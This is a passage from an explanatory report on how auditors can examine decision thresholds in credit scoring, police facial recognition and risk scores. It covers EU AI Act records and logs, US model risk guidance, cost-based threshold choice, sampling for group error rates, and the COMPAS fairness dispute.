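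The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which cover most of the lender's records about the system. They include the system's version, the origin and labelling of the training data, the tests and the provider's later changes. The word "threshold" does not appear, and the closest phrases are "the main classification choices" and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The first might mean the cut-off between acceptance and refusal, or only the choice of categories, such as what counts as default. The second is broad enough to cover a threshold that the provider built in and the reasons for it.

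The required accuracy figures support the broader reading, because a provider cannot calculate a false positive rate or precision without first picking a threshold. However, the provider could report only measures of the score itself, such as calibration. Even on the broader reading, a documented threshold might lack a date and an approver, because Annex IV requires the responsible people to date and sign test reports but not design choices.

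The gap is wider when the lender buys its scores, because Annex IV covers the provider's file and the deployer sets the threshold. If an agency supplies a score of 0.23 and the lender sets the refusal threshold at 0.20, Annex IV does not require either company to record that threshold.

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits their purpose. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not explicitly require a credit classifier's logs to include the inputs, score, version or threshold. The traceability requirement arguably implies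 all four, since nobody could replay a decision without them, but a provider could defend a less detailed log.

BAUER GROUP's draft compliance page, *Record-Keeping*, misreads this part of the Act by presenting the biometric list as the minimum for every high-risk system. The page also notes that Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. That may be enough for a complaint about a refused loan, but many defaults happen later. An auditor comparing scores with outcomes could find that the lender had already deleted the scores.

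Logs can also leave out the human part of a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that recording inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* guidance includes logging users' changes, which would at least capture the lender's overrides.

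According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider's instructions to the deployer must state the system's expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the circumstances that could reduce it. They must also explain how to interpret the output, where applicable, and how to store the logs, where relevant. They do not have to recommend a threshold, but the lender's auditor can still use them to check whether the lender treats the score as the agency intended. Applicants do not receive the instructions, though Article 86 gives some people a separate right to an explanation.

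Technical standards should eventually settle some of this detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, was available by that update. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

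The logging standard is the most important one for a replay. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the European draft had reached its enquiry stage and that a related international standard had reached its final draft. In October, the European Parliament's timeline still listed the European standard as under development.

### What American bank supervisors expect

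American banks have had guidance since 2011 on model risk, the danger of losses from relying on a model. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the 2011 letter, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 is less strict about records than SR 11-7. SR 11-7 called for documentation detailed enough for a person unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its main assumptions. SR 26-2 says only that "adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management". SR 11-7 also called for an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired, whereas SR 26-2 describes, as common industry practice, an inventory of models "under development or in use". Retired models matter for replaying decisions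 because, if a lender replaced its classifier in June, an auditor can repeat a refusal from March only on the retired version.

SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly than SR 11-7 did. Its definition covers only complex methods that use theories from statistics, economics or finance to estimate quantities from data. The word "complex" was not in SR 11-7's definition. The new definition also excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes and software" with no such theories behind "their design or use".

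The lender's classifier is still a model under this definition. A threshold that a manager simply chooses, such as refusing anyone who earns less than $30,000, is not. The 0.20 threshold is harder to place. Comparing 0.23 with 0.20 is arithmetic, and it produces a refusal instead of an estimate. But the threshold acts on a statistical estimate, so its use rests on theory, and its design does too if the lender derived it from the cost of a default. SR 26-2 also traces model risk to decisions that rely on a model's output, and warns that a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. The better reading is that the guidance covers the threshold as part of how the bank uses the classifier. The text does not state this explicitly, though, and a bank that preferred to leave its threshold undocumented could cite the exclusion.

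A bank with no threshold history would risk little, because the regulators' guidance sets no enforceable standards and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the regulators keep their power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. To use that power, an examiner would have to connect the missing history to such a violation or practice.

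At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the new guidance does not cover generative AI and that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use it. So a bank that scored loan applications with a language model, as Talenteria scores CVs, would have to design its own controls.

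### Model cards, datasheets and public registers

Developers can also document their systems voluntarily. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, many of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document on a model's intended use, test results and limitations. Developers who follow their template report which decision thresholds they used and why, a point that Annex IV leaves vague. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for training data, the datasheet, in which the dataset's creators explain why and how they collected the data and what it should be used for.

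Many developers leave parts of these forms blank. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least. For an auditor of the lender, a blank evaluation section would be the most serious gap, because that section should contain the error measures. Most models on the site are general-purpose components, though, so the findings may not reflect how fully a lender would document a credit classifier.

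Public registers mostly cover government systems. They describe each system but contain no case records, so nobody could replay a decision from an entry alone. The entries also vary in quality. Any reader can see what DWP left out of the record of its advances model, but the discrepancy about age between Rotterdam's entry and the city's model became known only because journalists had obtained the model and listed its inputs.

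## Examining how the threshold was set

A good threshold history shows when the lender adopted 0.20 and who approved it. An auditor then has to find out why the approver chose 0.20 rather than, say, 0.10 or 0.30. Suppose the lender tried all three thresholds on the same 10,000 applicants.

| Threshold | Defaulters refused | Defaulters accepted | Repayers refused | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
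| 0.10 | 800 | 200 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| 0.20 | 600 | 400 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 0.30 | 400 | 600 | 400 | 800 |

A lower threshold rejects more defaulters but also more good customers. With a given classifier, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, so someone has to decide how many good customers it is worth turning away to stop one more defaulter.

### Ways of choosing the number

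The most explicit way to set a threshold is to assign a number to the harm from each kind of mistake and pick the threshold with the lowest expected total harm. An auditor can then question those numbers directly.

Many organisations fix an error rate instead. If the lender's board decides to refuse no more than 5% of the 9,000 applicants who would repay, it can refuse 450 of them, which puts the threshold a little below 0.30. If the board insists on stopping 80% of defaulters, the threshold has to be 0.10, and the lender refuses 2,200 applicants who would repay. This classifier cannot meet both targets, though each sounds prudent. A board that adopts one without checking its effect on the other error does not know what trade-off it has made.

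Sometimes capacity determines the threshold. A lender with money for only 7,000 loans would accept the 7,000 applicants with the lowest scores and refuse the other 3,000, so its threshold would be 0.10 regardless of how much a wrong refusal costs. Rotterdam's top-10-percent rule for welfare investigations worked the same way. Such a threshold moves whenever the budget changes, even if nobody's risk has changed.

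Organisations can also copy a vendor's default. Many software libraries use 0.50 unless the user changes it. For a calibrated score, that threshold treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, and few lenders believe they are. Defaults are riskier still for face matching, because each company's software has its own scale. The Metropolitan Police's threshold of 0.6 is for NEC's software, while an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office has tested uses thresholds above 3,000. A force that changed supplier but kept its old threshold would be applying a different rule.

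### Deriving the cost rule

C_FP is the cost of a false positive, here a wrong refusal, and C_FN is the cost of a false negative, a missed default. If the score is calibrated, a fraction r of the applicants with score r would default and the remaining 1 − r would repay.

Refusing these applicants costs (1 − r) × C_FP per person on average, because the lender loses only the ones who would have repaid. Accepting them costs r × C_FN. Refusal is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

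(1 − r) × C_FP ≤ r × C_FN

and rearranging this gives r ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). The best threshold is therefore

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold t depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the lender can measure them in dollars or any other unit. If a missed default costs 4 and a wrong refusal costs 1, then t = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. If a wrong refusal costs 2 instead, then t = 2 / (2 + 4), or about 0.33. Adding up the costs at each of the three thresholds gives the same ordering.

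| Threshold | Total if a wrong refusal costs 1 | Total if a wrong refusal costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 200 × 4 + 2,200 × 1 = 3,000 | 200 × 4 + 2,200 × 2 = 5,200 |
| 0.20 | 400 × 4 + 900 × 1 = 2,500 | 400 × 4 + 900 × 2 = 3,400 |
| 0.30 | 600 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 2,800 | 600 × 4 + 400 × 2 = 3,200 |

A threshold of 0.20 has the lowest cost of the three in the first column, and 0.30 has the lowest in the second. The applicants and the classifier are the same in both.

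The lender doesn't need to know its costs exactly. Among these three thresholds, 0.20 is the cheapest whenever a missed default costs between 2.5 and 6.5 times as much as a wrong refusal. The choice is safe if the lender's accountants think the true ratio is from 3 to 5, but if they would accept anything from 2 to 10, another threshold could be cheaper and the case for 0.20 is weak.

The rule requires a calibrated score. Suppose a default costs 4, a wrong refusal costs 1, and only 10% of the applicants scored 0.20 would default. Accepting a hundred of them would cost 10 × 4 = 40 and refusing them would cost 90 × 1 = 90, yet the lender would refuse them all. A single threshold also assumes that the ratio of costs is the same for every applicant. A default on a $20,000 loan loses more than a default on a $2,000 loan, and so does a wrong refusal, but the two losses may not increase in the same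 proportion.

### Whose losses count

Whether a wrong refusal costs 1 or 2 depends largely on whose losses the lender counts. A lender that refuses a good customer loses the interest the customer would have paid. The customer may lose more than that, for example by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate or going without a car needed for work. If the lender counts only its own loss, the cost might be 1. Adding an equal loss for the customer raises the cost to 2 and moves the best of the three thresholds from 0.20 to 0.30. Another 700 people would then get loans, of whom 500 would repay and 200 would default.

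Counting applicants' losses doesn't always justify a more lenient threshold, because borrowers also suffer when they default. If debt collection and a ruined credit record double the loss per default from 4 to 8, the ratio returns to four to one and the threshold to 0.20. The lender can use its data to help estimate some of these losses, but not to decide whether to include them.

The same holds for public bodies. *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* argues that deciding which error rates are acceptable is a value judgement with ethical consequences, and that authorities should make their error analysis transparent and understandable.

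An auditor should ask for the document in which the lender compared thresholds before choosing one. It should give the expected errors at each setting, the assumed cost of each mistake, the source of the cost figures and whether they include losses to applicants. The auditor should also ask who took part in the decision. If the credit-risk team is accountable for defaults and nobody is accountable for lost customers, the team has a reason to lower the threshold. A document written after a complaint is weaker evidence than one written before launch, because the lender could justify almost any threshold by choosing a suitable ratio of costs.

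If the lender has no such paper, the auditor can work backwards from the threshold. Rearranging the cost rule gives C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t. A threshold of 0.20 implies that a missed default is 4 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and a threshold of 0.10 implies 9 times. Managers who have never discussed costs can still say whether they would defend a ratio of 9 to 1. However, the implied ratio doesn't prove what anyone thought at the time. For example, the lender that arrived at 0.10 because it had money for only 7,000 loans never held a view about the ratio.

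### The threshold for police face searches

British police have argued over the threshold for face searches, and parts of that argument are now public. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a CCTV still, they can search for the face in the Police National Database. Cognitec software compares the picture with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they have arrested, and returns a list of the closest faces. One setting limits the number of faces on the list, and another sets the minimum similarity score a face must reach to be included.

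Someone has to measure the errors at each threshold setting, because a similarity score is not a probability and the threshold therefore can't be calculated from how harmful each kind of error is. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports such a test, commissioned by the Home Office. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, recruited through agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets, along with about 180,000 custody images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in the database and 3,914 for people who did not. Any candidate returned for someone who is not in the database is a mistake, so the false positive rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one candidate.

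| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True matches found, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positive rate, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
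| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else about 10% of the time, against 0.1% for a white woman. Newspapers reported that this error was almost 100 times as common for Black women. At 0.70, the ratio was only about five to one, but the gap was far larger in practice, at more than 50 percentage points. The error rate also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

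At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives for any group. It did miss some true matches, finding 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects. A missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, which can hurt victims, but it does not put an innocent person under suspicion.

A false match puts at risk people whose custody photographs are in the database, usually those who resemble the person in the picture. The laboratory therefore points out that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears on the candidate lists more than the software's bias does. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9%, because police arrest relatively few Black women.

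#### Why police raised the threshold and then lowered it again

Police chiefs knew that the facial recognition software was biased long before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) draws on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. It reports that the chiefs learned in September 2024, from an earlier laboratory review, that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller.

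Forces complained after the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. They described the searches as "a once effective tactic" that had become much less useful. The following month, police went back to the old setting.

The forces had a serious argument that a higher threshold could have made them miss many more real suspects than the laboratory test suggests. The software still found over 90% of true matches at 0.90 in that test, but the pictures were mostly sharp, well-framed photographs. Police often have only a blurred frame from a camera high on a wall, and a poor picture lowers the similarity score of the right person too.

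The fall from 56% to 14% does not show that the stricter setting lost real suspects. The figures count searches that returned at least one candidate, right or wrong, so they also fall when a search stops returning the wrong person. The forces complained about losing leads, but leads that point to the wrong person do harm. To separate lost suspects from avoided mistakes, an auditor would take a sample of old searches in which investigators later established who the person was, rerun them at both settings, and count how often the right face dropped off the list.

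In the laboratory's table, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds 0.8 more true matches per hundred searches for people who are in the database, and returns a false candidate in 29.9 more of every hundred searches for people who are not. If half of all searches are for people in the database, that is about 37 extra false results for each extra true match. A police chief might accept that in a murder inquiry, where officers will check every name, and reject it for a shoplifting, but a single national threshold doesn't allow different settings for the two.

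Nobody outside can do this calculation for the real setting, because the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell the reporters what it was. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the setting police use, the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches where one existed. That suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, since the figure at 0.85 in the laboratory's table is 97.4%. The real false positive rate at any given setting is probably higher than the table shows, because the real database holds about a hundred times as many photographs as the test did, and each one is another chance of a false match.

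Responsibility for the threshold is divided among several bodies. In *Police* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister, Jones, says the Home Office commissioned the test as the system's provider so that the forces using it could satisfy themselves that they were meeting their equality duties. But the NPCC ordered the change of threshold. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, heard about the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

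#### Relying on officers to catch the errors

Forces defended the lower threshold by arguing that people, not software, decide whom to arrest. The Home Office likewise says that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare the faces and look for other evidence before acting. If those checks worked perfectly, a false candidate would take up only a few minutes of an officer's time, and a low threshold would be easy to justify. C_FP therefore depends on how good the checks are.

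Officers' checks of suggested matches have failed at least some of the time. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) recounts that the software had suggested Choudhury as a possible match, and that he spent 10 hours in a cell before officers showed him a picture of the suspect and laughed at how little the two men looked alike. Thames Valley Police acknowledged that bias in the technology might have played a part, but denied racial profiling because officers had compared the images themselves. In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he came 32nd on a list of suggested matches. A limit of ten candidates would have kept him off the list, so the length of the list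 deserves as much of an auditor's attention as the threshold.

These cases show that the checks can fail, but not how often they do. NPCC documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the database, which mainly shows that an absence of reports is weak evidence. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a fuller examination in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. Inspectors found that officers had relied too heavily on results in a small number of cases.

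The inspectorate's figures also suggest that searches now return possible matches more often. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The rate before the 2024 change was 56%. Police may have lowered the threshold further, but a bigger database or a different way of counting could also explain the rise. An auditor with the threshold history could quickly check whether the threshold was lowered.

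Better software can reduce the trade-off between missed matches and false ones. In the laboratory's test of the Idemia algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the software found every true match and returned no false ones, for any group, at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. On those pictures, police could choose any threshold in that range without trading one error for the other, though blurred pictures may bring the trade-off back. The Home Office bought a new algorithm and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database had been running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and that the company says its later versions are much less biased.

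### Decisions close to the line

Even a well-chosen threshold leads to very different decisions for people just above and just below it, although the evidence about them is nearly the same. In the lender's case, 2,200 of the 10,000 applicants score from 0.10 up to 0.30. Many of them could have received the opposite decision for reasons unrelated to how they handle money.

One reason is that a score is an estimate. If the applicant's score of 0.23 came from 100 identical past borrowers, 23 of whom defaulted, its standard error would be √(0.23 × 0.77 / 100), or about 0.04. The 95% interval would run from roughly 0.15 to 0.31, with the threshold well inside it. With 1,000 such borrowers, the interval would shrink to between 0.20 and 0.26, just above the threshold. Real classifiers don't count identical borrowers, but an auditor can get a comparable measure of uncertainty by drawing many random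 samples from the training records, refitting the classifier on each, and counting how often it refuses this applicant.

Wrong decisions near the threshold cost the lender very little on average, so it has little reason to worry about them. With costs of 4 and 1, refusing someone with a true risk of 0.23 costs 0.77 on average and accepting them costs 0.92. At exactly 0.20 the two are equal. For the applicant, though, the decision determines whether they get the loan. If the lender wants to treat these applicants better, it can send everyone between, say, 0.15 and 0.25 to a loan officer who asks for payslips or bank statements, which the classifier did not use.

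#### Drift

A threshold can also become wrong without anyone changing it. After a system goes into use, the people it scores may change, or the same facts about them may come to predict different outcomes, which engineers call drift. Suppose a recession raises everyone's odds of default by the same factor, so that applicants scored 0.20 now default 30% of the time. If the costs are still 4 and 1, the lender should refuse anyone whose true risk is 0.20 or more, which now means anyone scored about 0.13 or more. If the lender leaves the threshold at 0.20, it accepts applicants it should refuse by its own reasoning. In a recovery, it would instead refuse people it should accept.

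In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues studied a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Around the arrival of Covid-19 in 2020, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of those patients were sicker than usual, and the figures don't separate correct alerts from false ones. Still, the threshold was producing a different workload from the one staff had chosen it for.

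Drift is harder to see in lending, because the lender learns the outcomes only of people it accepted. An auditor can check whether accepted applicants with scores from 0.15 to 0.20 default at a rate of about 15% to 20%. If 30% of them default, the score is out of date. Refused applicants may also have become less likely to default than their scores predict, but the only direct way to find out is to accept a small random sample of them, which costs money. An auditor reviewing the threshold history needs as much explanation for a value that has stayed the same for five years as for one that changed last month.

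#### Equally good models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models perform about equally well overall but make different predictions about the same people. It arises because the data rarely determine one best model. Two developers who choose different settings, or one developer who trains twice from different random starting points, can end up with different classifiers and no statistical reason to prefer either.

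Suppose the lender's developers fit a second classifier that also refuses 600 defaulters and 900 repayers at a threshold of 0.20. It could accept 300 of the repayers and 100 of the defaulters whom the first one refused, and refuse 300 other repayers and 100 other defaulters instead. The error rates would be identical, so an auditor who looked only at the error table could not tell the two classifiers apart, even though 800 applicants, 8% of the total, would get a different decision.

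Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured how large the effect can be in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). They used records of criminal defendants in Florida, which the newsroom ProPublica had collected, to predict who would be arrested again. They then searched for other simple models that were at most 1% less accurate than the best one. Switching to one of these could change the prediction for over 17% of the defendants. For 44% of the defendants, at least one of these models gave a different prediction from the best model.

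Those are worst cases, because the researchers looked for the models that disagreed most and rearrest is hard to predict. Two ordinary refits of a credit classifier would probably disagree about fewer people, but the scores they disagree on need not be close to the threshold. One model may score an applicant at 0.15 and another at 0.35 because they weight a short credit history differently, so a review band around 0.20 would include neither score.

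An auditor can ask the lender for the other classifiers its developers considered, or have the developers fit more, and count the applicants whose decision depends on which classifier is used. The lender can reduce that number by averaging the scores of many classifiers. A single lender can fairly argue that it has to use some model and that none of the alternatives was better, since a person its classifier refuses could be accepted by a competitor's. This defense is much weaker for a credit agency that sells the same score to most of the market. Creel and Hellman locate the harm of arbitrary algorithms in such cases, where the same person is refused everywhere for no good reason.

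## Measuring errors at the threshold, overall and by group

Error rates can also differ widely between groups without this showing in the overall error table. Suppose the lender's 10,000 applicants fall into two groups, A and B, such as men and women, or people over and under 30.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Would default | 400 | 600 |
| Refused | 525 | 975 |
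| Refused, would default | 210 | 390 |
| Refused, would repay | 315 | 585 |
| Base rate | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| Refusal rate | 8.8% | 24.4% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 17.2% |

Precision is the same in both groups, so a refusal is equally good evidence of a future default in each. But people in group B who would repay are three times as likely to be refused as those in group A who would repay.

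### Drawing a sample

The invented table covers every applicant. A real auditor usually has to work from a sample, because establishing what happened in each case takes time. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the groups, the period, the definition of the outcome and the error rates to compare.
2. Draw cases at random from all the decisions in that period, sampling each group separately if one of them is small.
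3. Establish the true outcome of each case from evidence other than the score.
4. Count the errors at the threshold in use and calculate each error rate with its margin of error.
5. Calculate the difference between the groups, with a margin of error of its own.

The 95% margin of error for a rate r is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where n is the number of people in the rate's denominator. That number can be far smaller than the sample. A random 1,000 of the lender's applicants would include about 560 repayers from group A and 340 from group B, but only about 40 defaulters from A and 60 from B. If their error rates matched the table, the gap in false positive rates would be 11.6 percentage points, give or take 4.4, and the gap in true positive rates would be 12.5 points, give or take 19.6. The auditor could report the first gap with confidence but could not tell whether the second was real,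 even though it is slightly larger.

It is better to work out the sample size beforehand. To detect a gap between two rates r₁ and r₂, the auditor needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.84 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups do not differ.

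| Gap to detect | People needed in each group | Applicants to sample from A and from B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rates of 5.6% and 17.2% | 115 repayers | 124 and 136 |
| False positive rates of 10% and 15% | 683 repayers | 732 and 804 |
| False positive rates of 10% and 12% | 3,834 repayers | 4,108 and 4,511 |
| True positive rates of 52.5% and 65% | 240 defaulters | 3,600 and 1,600 |

The lender's real gap in false positive rates is so wide that an auditor could probably detect it with 260 files. Detecting a gap of two percentage points would require more applicants than group B has. An auditor who finds "no significant difference" in a few hundred files has therefore shown very little about small gaps, and should report the smallest gap the sample could have detected.

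Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor makes eight independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The auditor can apply a stricter standard to each comparison, or draw a fresh sample to check any gap that turns up.

### Testing one case at a time

An outside auditor may have to submit cases one by one to a system whose operator limits how many it will accept. If the auditor reruns an ordinary significance test after every case and stops at the first positive result, the real rate of false alarms rises far above 5%, because each of the hundreds of tests can produce a false positive.

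Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose a test designed for repeated checking. The test starts from a tolerance, such as a gap of five percentage points between two groups' refusal rates. After each case, the auditor finds the pair of rates within the tolerance that best fits the data, and the best-fitting pair outside it. The auditor then divides the probability of the data under the second pair by the probability under the first. If the ratio reaches 16, the auditor declares a violation. If it falls to about 0.21, the auditor declares compliance. Otherwise the auditor takes another case, up to a limit of 4,000.

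Suppose the auditor has submitted 100 applicants from each of the lender's two groups, and the system has refused 9 from A and 24 from B. Among pairs of refusal rates that differ by more than the tolerance, 9% and 24% fit these results best. Among pairs within the tolerance, the best fit is about 13.4% and 18.4%. The results are 6.7 times as probable under the first pair as under the second. The auditor has to continue because this ratio is below the required 16. If the proportions refused stayed the same, the ratio would pass 16 after about 290 applicants in total.

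Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried the method on neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, comparing men with women and repeating each audit 20 times. An auditor who saw only decisions needed about 200 cases on average when the true gap in positive predictions was 17 points, and about 2,400 when it was 9 points. Between a quarter and a third of the audits at the 9-point gap reached no conclusion. Access to the model's raw output, before its conversion into a probability, cut the average at that gap to about 700 cases. But the gap in average outputs is only a proxy for the gap in decisions, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

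Gaps in true positive rates were harder to settle. Two models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, both above the tolerance, yet 80% and 70% of their audits were inconclusive. A conventional test on all 3,362 cases gave the right answer every time. Sequential testing saves the most effort on large violations, so an auditor who expects a borderline result should plan to use a full sample. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat their stopping values as working settings and do not claim that these guarantee particular error rates.

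An auditor can use the method to compare refusal rates without knowing outcomes, but needs cases with known outcomes to compare error rates, whatever access the operator grants.

### Why equal precision leads to unequal error rates

The gap between the lender's groups follows from their base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN defaulters, and the lender refuses TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For every defaulter it refuses, it also refuses (1 − precision) / precision repayers, which is 1.5 when precision is 40%. Multiplying the two gives the number of repayers refused. Dividing by all (1 − p)N repayers gives the false positive rate, FPR:

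FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

The formula gives 0.0714 × 1.5 × 0.525 = 5.6% for group A and 0.1765 × 1.5 × 0.65 = 17.2% for group B. An auditor can also use it to split the gap into its sources. The odds of default, p/(1 − p), are 2.5 times as high in B, and the true positive rate is 1.24 times as high. Multiplied together, these two ratios account for the whole threefold difference.

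If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, except in trivial cases such as a classifier that produces no false positives.

#### The dispute over COMPAS

This arithmetic underlies the best-known argument about a risk score. COMPAS, made by Northpointe, rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low-risk.

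Northpointe replied that the high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups, meaning that similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend. Anthony Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration. They found that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides were correct about the facts. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, which are odds of 1.04 and 0.64. Even if COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each group, equal precision would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, the ratio of those odds.

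Critics also objected to ProPublica counting every score above 4 as high-risk, and suggested a cut-off of 7. Chouldechova found that large gaps remained at 7. She added that such a high cut-off is hard to reconcile with published estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm.

Each side measured something that matters to a different person. A judge who reads "high risk" needs the label to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of getting the label anyway. In Chouldechova's analysis, if a high-risk label adds two years to a sentence, the average extra time for non-reoffenders differs between two groups by two years multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. Where a high rating brings help, such as closer support after release, the same gap could benefit the group with the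 higher rate.

The formula explains the disparity but does not justify it. It takes the base rates as given, and the Florida records count only people who were caught. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference between the 51% and 39% base rates comes from policing, and the equal precision that Northpointe relied on partly reflects how well the scores predict arrests rather than reoffending.

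#### The same conflict in the score itself

Jon Kleinberg and co-authors proved a similar result that does not depend on any threshold. They considered three properties: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of defaulters is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of repayers. No score has all three unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of a group's defaulters and x the average score of its repayers. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the base rate:

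p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If y is the same in both groups, x can be the same only if the odds p/(1 − p) are also the same, or if prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0). Suppose the lender's defaulters had an average score of 0.35 in both groups. Its repayers would then average 0.046 in group A and 0.115 in group B, so repayers in B would on average be closer to the threshold wherever the lender set it.

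### Setting a separate threshold for each group

A lender can equalise one error rate across two groups by setting a separate threshold for each. For example, it could lower the threshold for group A to 0.17, refusing 238 defaulters and 437 repayers, and raise the threshold for group B to 0.30, refusing 265 defaulters and 265 repayers.

| | A at 0.20 | B at 0.20 | A at 0.17 | B at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
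| False positive rate | 5.6% | 17.2% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
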